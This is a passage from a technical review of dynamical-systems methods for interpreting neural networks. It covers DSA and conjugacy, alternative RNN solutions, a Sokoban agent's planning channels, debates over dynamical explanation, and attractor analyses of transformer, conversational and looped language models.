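Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, argue that neither a small nor a large distance shows whether two networks perform the same computation. Their standard is topological conjugacy. Two systems f and g are conjugate if some one-to-one relabelling h of their states, not necessarily a rotation, satisfies h(f(x)) = g(h(x)). Updating a state with f and then relabelling it gives the same result as relabelling it first and then updating it with g.

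DSA's last step can be applied directly to the update matrices of two-unit networks. In the first network, the earlier example, the second unit feeds into the first, and the eigenvalues are 0.99 and 0.5. In the second network, the units are unconnected and keep 99% and 50% of their values at each step. A linear change of coordinates turns one network into the other, but no rotation does, and the DSA distance between them is about 0.38. The unconnected network is about as far, at 0.39, from a network whose units keep 60% and 50% and which loses its memory within a few steps.

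DSA can also make the opposite error. Godara and colleagues give the example of Bernoulli shifts, which step through endless sequences of independent random symbols. Some of these shifts are not conjugate to each other, yet DSA could not distinguish them even with a perfect linear description of each.

One drawback of using conjugacy to compare memory is that it doesn't account for speed. A unit that keeps 99% of its value at each step is conjugate to one that keeps 50%, because raising each state to the power of about 69, while keeping its sign, converts the first into the second. Yet in a ten-step task, the first unit is a good memory and the second is nearly useless. DSA does detect this difference.

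Godara and colleagues propose a measure restricted to alignments produced by relabelling the states. In tests on one-variable systems, it identified relabelled copies that DSA did not. However, the family of relabellings they supplied included the correct one, and nobody knows which family to search for a policy with hundreds of units.

The original DSA also ignores inputs, which matters for agents because two identical networks receive different observations if their environments differ. *InputDSA* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) extends the method to separate a system's own dynamics from the effects of its inputs and compare each part. The paper names reinforcement-learning agents as one application.

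### Other solutions to the same task

Thousands of networks may share a structure because ordinary training favours it, rather than because the task requires it. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) tested this by training networks to avoid the usual solution.

Researchers trained an ordinary network, then trained a second one on the same task with an added penalty, which was high if a linear formula could predict the first network's activity from the second's. If they had instead penalised predicting the second network's activity from the first's, the second could have lowered the penalty by keeping the usual solution and adding large amounts of irrelevant activity. They then trained a third network that had to differ from both. The penalty excluded the activity that directly drives the output, because any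 successful networks must share it.

On the three-bit memory task, the second network had no attractor for any of the eight memories. Its state kept oscillating while its outputs stayed correct except for small visible errors. The third network had a fixed point for each memory, but none was stable. Another task required the network to remember an angle. Ordinary networks store the angle on a ring of fixed points, but in the second network the whole pattern of activity rotated during the delay. The states for different angles kept their order, so the network could still produce the right answer at the end.

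The angle task also illustrates the control for matching outputs. The alternative networks' activity still partly predicted that of the ordinary networks. The prediction failed once Qian and Pehlevan removed the activity that drives the output, so the similarity came only from doing the same task.

The performance of the alternative networks suggests that they use separate mechanisms and are not just poor copies of the usual solution. They usually did worse than ordinary networks under the training conditions, but the second was much better at remembering angles when both the noise and the memory demand were high, and the third was moderately better at integrating very noisy signals. Qian and Pehlevan compared only two alternative networks per task with 40 ordinary ones, so they showed that other solutions exist but not how common they are. All the ordinary networks on the integration task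 developed line attractors.

Less deliberate choices can also change the mechanism a network learns. Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, trained more than 35,000 networks to wait after a cue and then respond. Some networks used slow points to delay the response, and others used a limit cycle that produced the response at the right moment. Among networks that learned the task, longer delays and higher learning rates favoured limit cycles. Requiring the network to stop responding after its answer also favoured limit cycles and almost eliminated slow points. One network changed from slow points to a limit cycle during training.

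A simple model explains why slow points are difficult to learn for long delays. Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, describe the motion past a slow point as

dκ/dt = r + κ²

where κ is the position along the slow direction and r is a small positive number set by training. Starting from 0, the state takes π/(2√r) units of time to escape. A delay of 100 requires r to be about 0.00025, and a delay of 200 requires about 0.00006. If an update is slightly too large, r becomes negative, a true fixed point appears and the state never leaves. In a comparable model of a limit cycle, training only has to adjust the speed of rotation. Kurtkaya and colleagues calculate that doubling the delay reduces the highest workable learning rate by a factor of 16 to 32 for slow points, but only 4 to 8 for limit cycles.

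A network with slow points and one with a limit cycle can be indistinguishable during a trial. After the trial ends, the first settles down, while the second repeats the sequence and may respond again. Running the network past the end of the trial is therefore an easy way to tell which mechanism it uses, even if the extra time is irrelevant to the task.

A single network may also combine mechanisms. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks to switch between four rhythms. The networks switched by activating different units, by shifting the average activity to a region with a different natural frequency, or by changing the timing between units so that some rhythms cancelled out. Networks from different training runs used different methods for the same pair of rhythms, so analyzing one network could not have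 described them all.

### An agent explained from its weights

Researchers have explained some agents without mentioning attractors. One of the most detailed of these explanations is of an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent's recurrent network has three layers of 32 channels each, and it updates the layers three times before every move. Each channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board.

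Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set a three-part standard for showing that a model-free agent plans. They decoded future moves from its hidden state, watched the decoded plan develop, and altered the plan to check that the agent's behaviour changed accordingly. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that decoders were unnecessary because individual channels already contained the plan. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box right from that square. They classified 59 of the 96 channels as path channels of this kind.

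To test the classification, the researchers erased what the channels had carried over from the previous step but let the network recompute them from the current observation. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Because the two groups differ in size, they also erased random sets of 37 path channels, which reduced the share by 41.3%. They also edited the channels for box movements to make the agent choose a different move, and succeeded in 86.3% of cases.

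The weights explain how the plan develops. The network first marks a few squares next to the boxes and targets. Small grids of weights, called kernels, then extend the path square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Walls produce negative values, which travel back along a dead-end path and erase it. If there are two possible routes, the channels for different directions inhibit each other until only one route stays active. When the researchers removed the kernels responsible for this inhibition, both routes stayed active.

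The account also led to a fix for one of the network's failures. The network, trained on 10×10 boards, failed on a 40×40 level because the values in the path channels faded as the path grew longer. Strengthening the kernels that update the hidden state allowed it to solve the level. The paper's main text gives the multiplier as 1.4, but according to its appendix, 1.2 solved the level, while 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop and made other activity chaotic.

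A dynamical analysis could explain why a multiplier of 1.2 works and 1.4 does not. Suppose each square passes on 90% of its value to the next. After 10 squares 35% remains, but after 40 only 1.5%. Multiplying by 1.2 raises the 90% to 108%, so the signal grows until it reaches the limit of the units' range. Computing the real network's eigenvalues and Lyapunov exponents for a range of multipliers would show where signals stop fading and where chaos begins, and so predict the usable range without trial and error.

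Researchers could also use an attractor account to measure how firmly the agent holds a plan. Two equally good routes that inhibit each other resemble the one-unit memory, with an attractor for each choice and a border between their basins. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) imposed a worse plan on the same agent in an earlier study, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. When they stopped intervening, the network usually returned to a better plan. The better plan may be an attractor, but the researchers edited only one square at a time, so the network could also have rebuilt the plan from the squares they left alone. Varying how much of the plan is edited, up to the whole plan, would distinguish these explanations.

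However, a list of attractors alone would poorly explain this agent. Each puzzle provides a different input and so has its own fixed points, which consist of thousands of numbers each and cannot be inferred from those of another puzzle. The kernels, in contrast, are the same at every square of every puzzle. The list would also omit what each channel represents and how walls block a path.

The weight-based account also passes the test of recurrence, since Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and kernels in four other networks trained from different random seeds. The account is still incomplete because they could not label 21 of the channels and do not know how the agent decides when to leave one box and move another.

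### Does a dynamical description explain anything?

Philosophers have debated a related question about the mind and brain since the 1990s. In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), Tim van Gelder compares two ways to keep a steam engine at a constant speed. A computer could measure the speed, compare it with the target, calculate a correction and adjust the valve. In James Watt's governor, the engine spins a pair of weighted arms, which rise as the engine speeds up and close the valve, without any of those separate steps. The arms and engine continuously affect each other, and van Gelder argues that differential equations for their joint motion are the right way to explain this behaviour. He suggests that cognition may work in a similar way.

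David Kaplan and Carl Craver disagree in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011). They accept that such equations can describe and predict behaviour, but argue that a model explains it only if the model's variables correspond to parts or activities of the mechanism, and the relations between variables correspond to causal relations between those parts. One of their examples is Haken, Kelso and Bunz's 1985 model of people moving their two index fingers back and forth. If people start with the fingers alternating and speed up, the fingers suddenly begin to move in unison. With φ as the difference in timing between the fingers, the model is

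dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Moving in unison (φ = 0) is always stable, while alternating (φ = π) is stable only if b is more than a quarter of a. The ratio b/a falls as the movement speeds up, and people switch to unison once alternating is no longer stable. The model also correctly predicts that people recover more slowly from disturbances just before switching. But φ is a measurement of the fingers, and nothing in the equation corresponds to the nerves and muscles that move them. Kaplan and Craver therefore argue that the model describes the switch without explaining it.

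Carlos Zednik replies in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation* (2011) that many dynamical models do describe mechanisms. In one of his examples, an agent by Beer, the equations refer to specific parts of a simulated nervous system, a body and its surroundings. Lauren Ross makes a different objection in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* (2015). Many kinds of neuron can begin firing at a very low rate when their input rises past a threshold, although their molecular details differ. Mathematicians can reduce models of all these neurons to the same simple equation. Ross argues that this reduction explains why the neurons behave alike, and that a list of one neuron's molecular parts would not.

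Trained networks often meet Kaplan and Craver's requirement more easily than the finger model. The hidden state consists of real parts of the network, the update rule specifies how they affect each other, and an experimenter can change any of them. A fixed point or Jacobian calculated from that rule therefore describes the network's causal organisation, even if no single unit corresponds to it. A loop seen only in a plot of recorded states is closer to φ, because it may predict the agent's behaviour without identifying what produces it. Pushes and removals, such as those that stopped the sentiment network from responding to "not", can provide the causal evidence.

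Ross's argument applies to the question of why thousands of networks with different architectures develop the same eight attractors. The weights of any one network cannot explain this similarity. But the task alone cannot explain it either, because Qian and Pehlevan's oscillating networks perform the same task without those attractors. A full explanation would also have to show why ordinary training so consistently leads to fixed points.

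## Applying the method to transformer language models

The fixed-point search requires a network with a state of fixed size, a single update rule, and an input that the analyst can hold constant. A transformer language model has none of these in the same form. Researchers still use the terms "attractor", "basin" and "chaos" to describe language models, but often in a weaker sense than for recurrent networks.

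A language model reads and writes text in tokens. For each token it keeps a vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, this vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward network then processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's vector into a probability for each possible next token.

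### What counts as the state

Every attention layer stores keys and values for each token it has read. The keys determine how strongly later tokens attend to that token, and the values are what they receive from it. Together these vectors are the model's memory. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each of the 32 layers has eight key-value heads with a width of 128, so each token adds

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 = 65,536

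numbers to the memory. By comparison, the walking-robot controller that Rush and colleagues studied has 128 hidden values and 128 cell values, or 256 numbers in all. A single token therefore adds 256 times as much as the robot's entire state. After 1,000 tokens the memory holds 65.5 million numbers. At Llama 3.1's limit of about 128,000 tokens it holds 8.4 billion, which is more than the number of weights in the model.

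The growth of this memory is a bigger problem than its size, because a memory that gains 65,536 numbers at every step can't have a fixed point. Stability also differs. A small change to the settled one-unit memory soon dies away, but a change to a stored key stays at full size for as long as the model keeps that token. The changed key has no effect unless a later token attends to it.

One solution is to limit the model to a window of recent tokens, which gives the state a fixed size. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) defines the state this way. At each step, the oldest token's vectors leave the window and a new token's vectors enter.

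Standard software can compute the product Jv, the effect of a small push v, without forming the Jacobian J. This takes about as long as a few runs of the network, and it avoids storing the full matrix, which would be far too large, with about 4 × 10¹⁵ entries for a memory of 65.5 million numbers. Jaca and colleagues used such products to measure how much an attention layer can stretch a disturbance to a whole text. They took a random direction and multiplied it by J and then by J's transpose, repeating the two multiplications 50 times so that it turned towards the direction of greatest stretching. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, the greatest stretching factor was above 1 at every layer.

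The input is harder to deal with because each token a model writes becomes its next input, and messages from users or software can arrive at any time. Holding the input constant would mean feeding the model the same token forever, which rarely happens in use. Researchers would also have to interpret the resulting directions. Maheswaranathan and colleagues could interpret the slow direction in their sentiment network because the network had a single output score and they could sort words into positive and negative. A direction in a language model's memory may affect thousands of possible continuations in different ways.

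Researchers have therefore studied smaller states and used three different definitions of a time step.

| Time step | Usual state | Update rule | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | One token's residual stream | Different weights at every layer | The sequence ends after a few dozen steps |
| One token | The latest token's vector, or a window of recent vectors | The same weights at every step | Stored keys and values also affect what happens next |
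| One turn | A text, or a vector that represents its meaning | The same model, usually with the same instructions | A transcript grows, and random sampling can change the result |

To test whether any of these systems has an attractor, an experimenter can measure whether states that start apart converge and whether a state pushed away from the proposed attractor returns to it.

### Layers as time

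*Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) gives the most direct test of recovery. Fernando and Guitchounts recorded the last token's residual stream in Llama 3.1 8B for 1,000 short texts and found the first two principal components. They then ran the model on one prompt and replaced its state at a chosen layer with different points from the plane of those components. After replacements at layers 7, 15 and 23, the state tended to move back towards its usual path. After replacements at layers 0 and 31, it often ended up far away. Layer 31 is the last layer, so no later layer can correct a replacement made there.

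This is evidence of recovery, but only in two dimensions. The replacement states consisted of the average state plus a position in the plane, so they lacked nearly everything specific to the prompt. All 1,000 texts also follow much the same path in that plane, so a state could return to the path without regaining any information that distinguishes its prompt. A better test would be to check whether the model still predicted the same next token.

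Fernando and Guitchounts also plotted the value of each unit against its rate of change from layer to layer. The curves made about 11 rotations on average, which they compare to unstable periodic orbits. However, any value that repeatedly rises and falls traces loops in such a plot, because the point moves right when the rate of change is positive and left when it is negative. A periodic orbit also has to return to the same state under the same rule, but every layer has different weights.

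In a later study, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed exact Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. Multiplying the Jacobians of all the layers gives the effect of a small push at the first layer on the final state. To measure how many directions dominate this effect, they used the effective rank:

exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ²

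Here σᵢ is the factor by which the layers together stretch direction i. If they stretched all 4,096 directions equally, the effective rank would be 4,096, but in the trained Llama model it was 6.7. In OLMo it fell from about 326 before training to about 42 after, so training causes much of the concentration.

Fernando and Guitchounts conclude from the effective rank that only about seven directions persist through Llama's layers, but effective rank measures how much directions are stretched relative to one another. Suppose a network stretches one direction by a factor of 1,000 and leaves the other 4,095 unchanged. The effective rank is then about 1.06, even though no disturbance has shrunk. A low effective rank therefore doesn't show that states converge. The individual Jacobians have expanding directions at every depth, which is evidence against a simple attractor.

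They also report that about 98% of the eigenvalues come in complex pairs, and infer that the layers rotate information. A matrix of the same size filled with independent random numbers would have about 99% complex eigenvalues, so this figure alone is not evidence of anything the model learned. The comparison of OLMo before and after training is much stronger evidence. Before training, the Jacobians of nearly all its layers were close to symmetric, and training made those of the early and middle layers much less symmetric.

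Jaca and colleagues followed small disturbances to a single token through the layers of their model. The disturbances grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle, and shrank in the last layers. In the middle layers their size was almost exactly proportional to that of the initial disturbance, so a linear approximation describes small disturbances well. Attention and the feedforward networks could both enlarge a disturbance. Normalisation, which rescales the token's vector before each of them, removed the part of the disturbance that pointed along that vector. The shrinkage in the last layers is a form of convergence, but it happens over a few layers that each apply different rules, and the disturbance doesn't have to disappear.

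### Clusters and basins between layers

Some studies use "attractor" for a cluster of similar states. In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, Chytas and Singh (2026) compared Llama's states for prompts about four fictional worlds, including Narnia and Star Wars. By layer 24, prompts about the same world had similar states even when the prompts shared almost no keywords. Prompts about programming languages clustered at layer 19 and those about natural languages at layer 27. Chytas and Singh define a concept's attractor as the average state of its prompts at the chosen layer.

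To connect these clusters to dynamics, they fit a map h → Mh + t that, when applied repeatedly, carries the states from layer 0 to the cluster. They require M to shrink all distances, so by Banach's theorem the map would have an attractor whatever the data. Only the quality of the fit can provide evidence about the model, and even a good fit would not show that Llama's layers apply the same map repeatedly.

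The averages are useful even if there are no attractors. In a test where a model has to withhold facts about certain fictional authors, Chytas and Singh block an answer if the model's state is too similar to the average for one of those authors. On the easiest version, this reduced a measure of overlap with the forbidden answers from 97.67 to 0.48 without changing the model's general performance. On the hardest version, the overlap fell to only 19.54. The method works as a concept detector, which only requires the states to be distinguishable. To test for convergence, one could perturb a Narnia prompt's state at an early layer and check whether it still reached the Narnia cluster.

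Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, are more careful with the terms. They define a basin as a set of states that lead to the same output through the remaining layers, and note that this is not a basin in the strict sense. In a GPT-style model, they suppressed attention to the rest of the text from a chosen layer onward. Starting later generally changed the predictions less. They suggest that attention selects a basin early on and the feedforward networks then refine the state within it. However, a later start also disrupts fewer layers, so the effect would tend to shrink even if every layer mattered equally. Suppressing attention in the same number of layers at different depths would be a fairer comparison.

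### Reading correctness from the path

The path through the layers may also indicate whether an answer is correct. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) first tried simple measures such as the path's speed and curvature. Speed helped on some benchmarks with Llama, but no measure worked consistently across tasks and models. They then trained an LSTM on the change in state from each layer to the next, at every token. On benchmarks it had not been trained on, the LSTM judged answers better than classifiers that used only one layer.

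*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) examines what these displacements omit. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the LSTM picked the correct answer 62.2% of the time, compared with 68.6% for a linear classifier using the state at one middle layer. Adding two limited descriptions of the state to the displacements improved accuracy on unfamiliar reasoning benchmarks by up to 12%. One gives the state's general region, and the other gives its direction at several layers.

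The one-unit memory shows why motion alone can be insufficient. The state is at rest at both +0.957 and −0.957, so the displacement is zero in both cases and can't be used to tell which value the network has stored. A complete record of displacements can be used to recover the value, because adding them to the starting state gives the current state. The lower score on ARC-Challenge may therefore be partly due to a weakness of the LSTM, which had access to the displacements from every layer.

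Both studies predict correctness without changing the states. They show that the path contains information about whether an answer is right, but the model may not use that information to produce the answer.

### Tokens as time

A language model applies the same weights from one token to the next, so this definition of time is closer to that of a recurrent network. Jaca and colleagues added tiny disturbances to the vectors representing a prompt and had the model generate text by always picking the most probable token. In about 90% of pairs of runs, the two texts were identical at first, and the distance between their latest states could even shrink. When the tokens first differed, the distance jumped. Exponential curves fit this growth poorly, so the researchers also counted how many tokens the model generated before the first difference.

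They interpret the jumps as evidence of chaos. The result shows that the model is sensitive to tiny disturbances, but one such separation doesn't establish chaos. In the one-unit memory, starting states of +0.0001 and −0.0001 end at opposite attractors, although the system isn't chaotic. Choosing the most probable token creates a similar border wherever two tokens are almost equally probable. Chaos would require small differences to keep growing throughout the text. One could test this by applying new disturbances at many points along the same run and measuring how often they change what follows.

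Jaca and colleagues also limited how far back the model could attend. When each token could attend only to itself, the runs never separated, because a disturbance could not reach later tokens. With very short windows, they separated almost immediately. With intermediate windows, they again never separated, because the model wrote enough identical tokens for the disturbed prompt to drop out of the window. With long windows, they separated after a delay. The recovery at intermediate lengths is real, but it happens because the model can no longer attend to the disturbance, and the model's dynamics may have done nothing to correct it.

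This experiment also shows a problem with following only the latest token's vector, as many studies do. The latest vectors in the two runs can be nearly the same while the disturbance remains in the prompt's stored vectors. The final vector at each step determines the probabilities for the next token, but later tokens also depend on the stored keys and values. Two stories might both continue with "the" and then differ in which character comes next. The latest vector is therefore not the whole state, just as an agent's observation in the T-Maze corridor is not enough to predict its turn.

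A transformer can attend to earlier tokens as well as the latest one, so a path of latest-token vectors can cross itself and leave the crossing in different directions, even if the model is deterministic. Jaca and colleagues found that distances between individual vectors were noisy and poorly related to differences in meaning, so they compared windows of 16 tokens or converted whole sentences into vectors. These measurements are smoother, but they still leave out older text that the model can attend to.

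### Oscillation in reasoning

Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, also follows the latest token's final-layer vector. The study covers more than 25,000 examples of step-by-step reasoning in law, science, code and mathematics by Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. For each pair of successive steps, Anderson calculated the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is near 1 if the state keeps moving the same way and near −1 if it reverses. The average was about −0.4 in every subject and for both model sizes. Anderson concludes that reasoning oscillates instead of flowing smoothly towards attractors, and suggests that attention and the feedforward networks push in opposite directions.

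A value of −0.4 is close to what unrelated states would give. If every state in a high-dimensional space is an independent random vector, the average cosine between successive steps is about −0.5, because a step to an unusual position usually precedes a step back towards the middle. A system with an attractor can give −0.4 exactly. Suppose that each unit keeps a fraction r of its value and receives new random input at every step:

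h(t+1) = r h(t) + noise

With many units, the cosine is about −(1 − r)/2, or −0.4 if r is 0.2, even though every state would converge to zero without the noise. In a language model, the changing tokens could have the same effect as the noise.

The negative cosine could reflect either an oscillation or convergence disturbed by new tokens. It also doesn't isolate the effect of attention from that of the feedforward networks, because Anderson measured the state after both had acted. Comparing the cosine with its value for the same states in random order would show how much it depends on their order.

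Anderson also found that the direction from start to finish became more consistent in legal reasoning, with an alignment of 0.94 in the larger model. This could indicate a preferred route to an answer, but it could also occur if the legal examples began and ended with similar words, because the measure uses only the first and last states. Starting the model from altered reasoning and checking whether it returned to the route would help to distinguish these explanations.

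### Paraphrases that repeat

The state is sometimes easy to define when each step is a full turn. If a model repeatedly rewrites a text and receives only the latest version each time, that text is the complete state, apart from fixed instructions and any randomness in sampling. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this setup by asking models to paraphrase their own output 15 times. They used 1,000 English sentences, along with longer passages and Chinese texts.

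The models soon began to alternate between two similar sets of wordings. To measure this, Wang and colleagues calculated the edit distance between each version and the one two rounds earlier, from 0 for identical texts to 1 for completely different ones. They subtracted the average from 1 to get a periodicity score. For English sentences, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.60. A text that never changed would also score 1, so the score alone does not prove alternation. Comparing every pair of rounds gives stronger evidence, because even-numbered versions resembled each other more than they resembled odd-numbered ones.

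The task helps to explain the cycle. The instruction to paraphrase discourages the model from returning the same text, which makes a fixed point less likely. If version B is a likely paraphrase of A, then A is often a likely paraphrase of B, so the model returns to A. When Wang and colleagues also gave the model the previous version and required the new one to differ from both, its output tended to repeat every three rounds. Repeated translation between two languages and repeated polishing also produced two-round cycles.

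These cycles also withstood disturbances. Editing 5% of the text after each round reduced the periodicity score from 0.77 to 0.73 for synonyms, 0.66 for insertions and deletions, and 0.62 for swapped words. The pattern continued when the researchers switched between four models or four sets of instructions. But the score doesn't measure whether a disturbed text returned to its original cycle or settled into a new one. Starting from several human paraphrases of the same sentence would show whether one cycle attracts different wordings. At each round the researchers kept the most probable of ten paraphrases, which may have made convergence easier.

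Repeated rewriting doesn't always converge. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one loop that settled into a dense cluster of similar texts and another that kept drifting in meaning. The difference came from the prompt. An attractor of such a loop therefore depends on both the model and its prompt, just as a robot policy's attractors depend on the body it controls.

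### Conversations between models

In a conversation, the state is the whole transcript, which never returns to an earlier value because every message makes it longer. An attractor can therefore only be a recurring kind of text. The best-known example is the "spiritual bliss" attractor state, which Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025). According to the summary in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), more than 90% of the conversations between two copies of Claude moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with few words.

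Such a high rate is evidence of convergence. One proposed explanation is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone, so the tone builds over many turns. To test recovery, researchers would need to interrupt the conversation with an unrelated task and then let the two copies continue. If the copies returned to gratitude and symbols after many different interruptions, the word "attractor" would be much better justified. Researchers would also need to repeat the test with the earlier messages removed, because a model may be imitating the text it can still see.

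Ko and Geiping looked for model-specific end states in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They converted each message into a vector of 384 numbers and subtracted the average for its topic. In debates between two copies of one model, the messages began in a shared region and moved towards regions that differed between models. The end regions were similar when they removed the assigned sides or repeated selected debates with three random seeds.

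Their separation score is weaker evidence than it seems. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final messages by the spread of one model's messages around its own average. Ko and Geiping treat any value above 1 as a sign of separation. But for models A and B, the score equals

1 + (spread of B + squared distance between the averages) / spread of A

The score is above 1 even if the two groups have the same average. Two completely overlapping groups with equal spread would score 2, and four of the eight models scored below 2. The plots and repeated runs are therefore better evidence for distinct end regions than the score is.

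Debates between different models test how easily a partner can move a model from its usual end region. Ko and Geiping measured how far a model's final message moved from that region towards the one its partner reaches when debating itself, on a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (the whole distance). The average was 0.27 for Claude Haiku and 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano. Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation itself, as Haiku often does. Because the partner influences the model throughout the debate, these results don't show whether the model would return to its usual region once that influence stopped. One could test this by replacing the partner with a copy of the original model halfway through.

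Models other than Claude also reach the "spiritual bliss" end state that Anthropic reported. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026), six models from different labs each held 60-message conversations with themselves, and several reached this state. The researchers then tested how the models responded to harmful requests. Conversation increased the share of safe responses, and conversations that ended in spiritual bliss produced the safest responses overall. The end state is therefore associated with later behaviour as well as a style of writing, but these results don't establish that conversations from many starting points converge on it.

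### From text loops to agents

None of these experiments explains the policy of a language-model agent that pursues a goal with tools. The paraphrasing models had no goal beyond rewriting the text, and the debating models had no environment apart from each other. An agent that writes software, for example, also changes files and reads the results of its tests. The full state would have to include the agent's memory and its environment, as in Li and colleagues' analysis of game-playing agents.

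Suppose such an agent keeps running the same failing command. Its actions repeat, but its state doesn't, because each failure adds text to the transcript. After ten attempts, the agent may continue because it still predicts that the command will work, or because the ten earlier attempts in the transcript make another one likely. An experimenter could remove some of the failures, change the error message or restore the files, and see which changes end the loop. These tests would reveal more about the policy than a plot of its hidden states, without requiring a complete Jacobian.

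The state is easier to define in models with fixed-size recurrent layers. The largest of the original Mamba language models, with 2.8 billion parameters, stores about 5.2 million numbers in its recurrent layers, however long the text becomes. The 8-billion-parameter Llama adds about that many numbers to its state every 80 tokens. At each step, Mamba multiplies every stored number by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input, then adds new information.

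With a constant input, the first layer must therefore converge to a single state. Its output then becomes constant, so each later layer converges in turn. Unlike the one-unit memory, a Mamba model that receives the same token forever has just one attractor. It can still retain information for a long time if the factors are close to 1 or if it writes text that it later reads. A fixed-point search with a constant token would miss both mechanisms, so slow points and the closed loop of generated text matter more for these models. The loops in Mamba policies that play games also depend on a closed loop with the environment.

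### Features and circuits

Much research on language models explains them through learned features and circuits rather than attractors and trajectories. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that expresses a model's internal state as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers can often match these directions, called features, to a meaning such as a place or a topic. Circuit analysis traces how particular attention heads and feedforward networks use such information to produce an answer.

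These methods show what a model's internal activity represents, which an eigenvector does not. For explaining why a model named one city rather than another, a circuit that connects the relevant facts to the answer will usually be more useful than an effective rank or a Lyapunov exponent. Fernando and Guitchounts argue that these methods do not show how later layers amplify, compress or redirect a disturbance. Dynamical measurements capture these effects directly.

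The two approaches can also work together, with a known feature giving the meaning of a change in the state and the dynamics describing what happens to that change. An analyst could push the state along the feature and use Jacobian products to calculate how much of the push reaches each later layer or token. The analyst could then try larger pushes to see where the linear prediction fails and whether the language model's answer changes. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo combined the approaches similarly when they measured how "not" changed the effect of words whose meanings they already knew.

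## Applying the method to language models that repeat their layers

A looped language model applies the same block of layers several times before it outputs a token. This gives an analyst the single repeated rule that an ordinary transformer's layers lack.

A well-studied example is Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion weights that Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. Two opening layers, the prelude, convert the text into a vector for each token. A block of four layers then runs repeatedly. Two closing layers, the coda, turn the final state into a probability for each possible next token:

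e = P(x)

s(i) = R(e, s(i−1)), for i = 1 to r

p = C(s(r))

Here x is the text, e is the output of the opening layers and s(i) is the state after pass i. The loop starts from random numbers. The number of passes r varied randomly during training and averaged 32. With 32 passes, the text goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

For a given text, the state keeps the same size, the block keeps the same weights, and e stays constant from pass to pass, as the fixed-point search requires. The text determines e, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a constant input. However, the state has to include every token's vector, because a token's vector can settle completely only once the earlier vectors it attends to have settled.

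The idea of computing with such fixed points comes from deep equilibrium models, which Bai, Kolter and Koltun introduced in 2019. These networks use a numerical solver in place of a set number of layers. The solver finds a state that applying the layer again would leave unchanged, and the network computes its output from that state. Huginn's training doesn't require a fixed point, but Geiping and colleagues found that many tokens reached one.

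### Why the loop needs the input at every pass

Huginn's block receives e at every pass, a design known as input injection. A loop with one number shows why this matters. Suppose that each pass halves the state and adds the input:

s(i) = 0.5 s(i−1) + e

If e is 1, the state converges to 2 from any starting value. If e is 3, it converges to 6. If the input is instead used only as the starting state, and each pass halves that state, the state converges to 0 for every input and the information about the input is lost.

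A loop without injection can do better than this by having several attractors, as the one-unit memory does, but the input can then only select one of them. Labovich (2026) proves in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* that for almost all weights the fixed points of such a loop are isolated. A continuous line of fixed points would require an eigenvalue of exactly 1, which is also why exact line attractors break so easily. The theorem does not settle whether a loop could keep information in slow directions for a limited number of passes.

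Labovich also trained small looped transformers on chess, Sudoku and running sums of bits. On the running sums, every model without injection scored 0%. These models were trained on 32-bit sequences and tested on 512-bit ones, so they also had to work on a state of a different size.

### Four models over 128 passes

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether looped language models converge in practice. They gave four models 256 school math problems from the GSM8K dataset, along with the worked solutions. They ran each model for 128 passes and measured how far the state after each layer was from the state after that same layer on pass 128.

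| Model | Passes in training | Input injection | Result over 128 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn, 3.5 billion weights | 32 on average | Yes | Converges |
| Retrofitted Llama, 1 billion | 32 | Yes | Converges |
| Parcae, 770 million | 8 on average | Yes | Converges |
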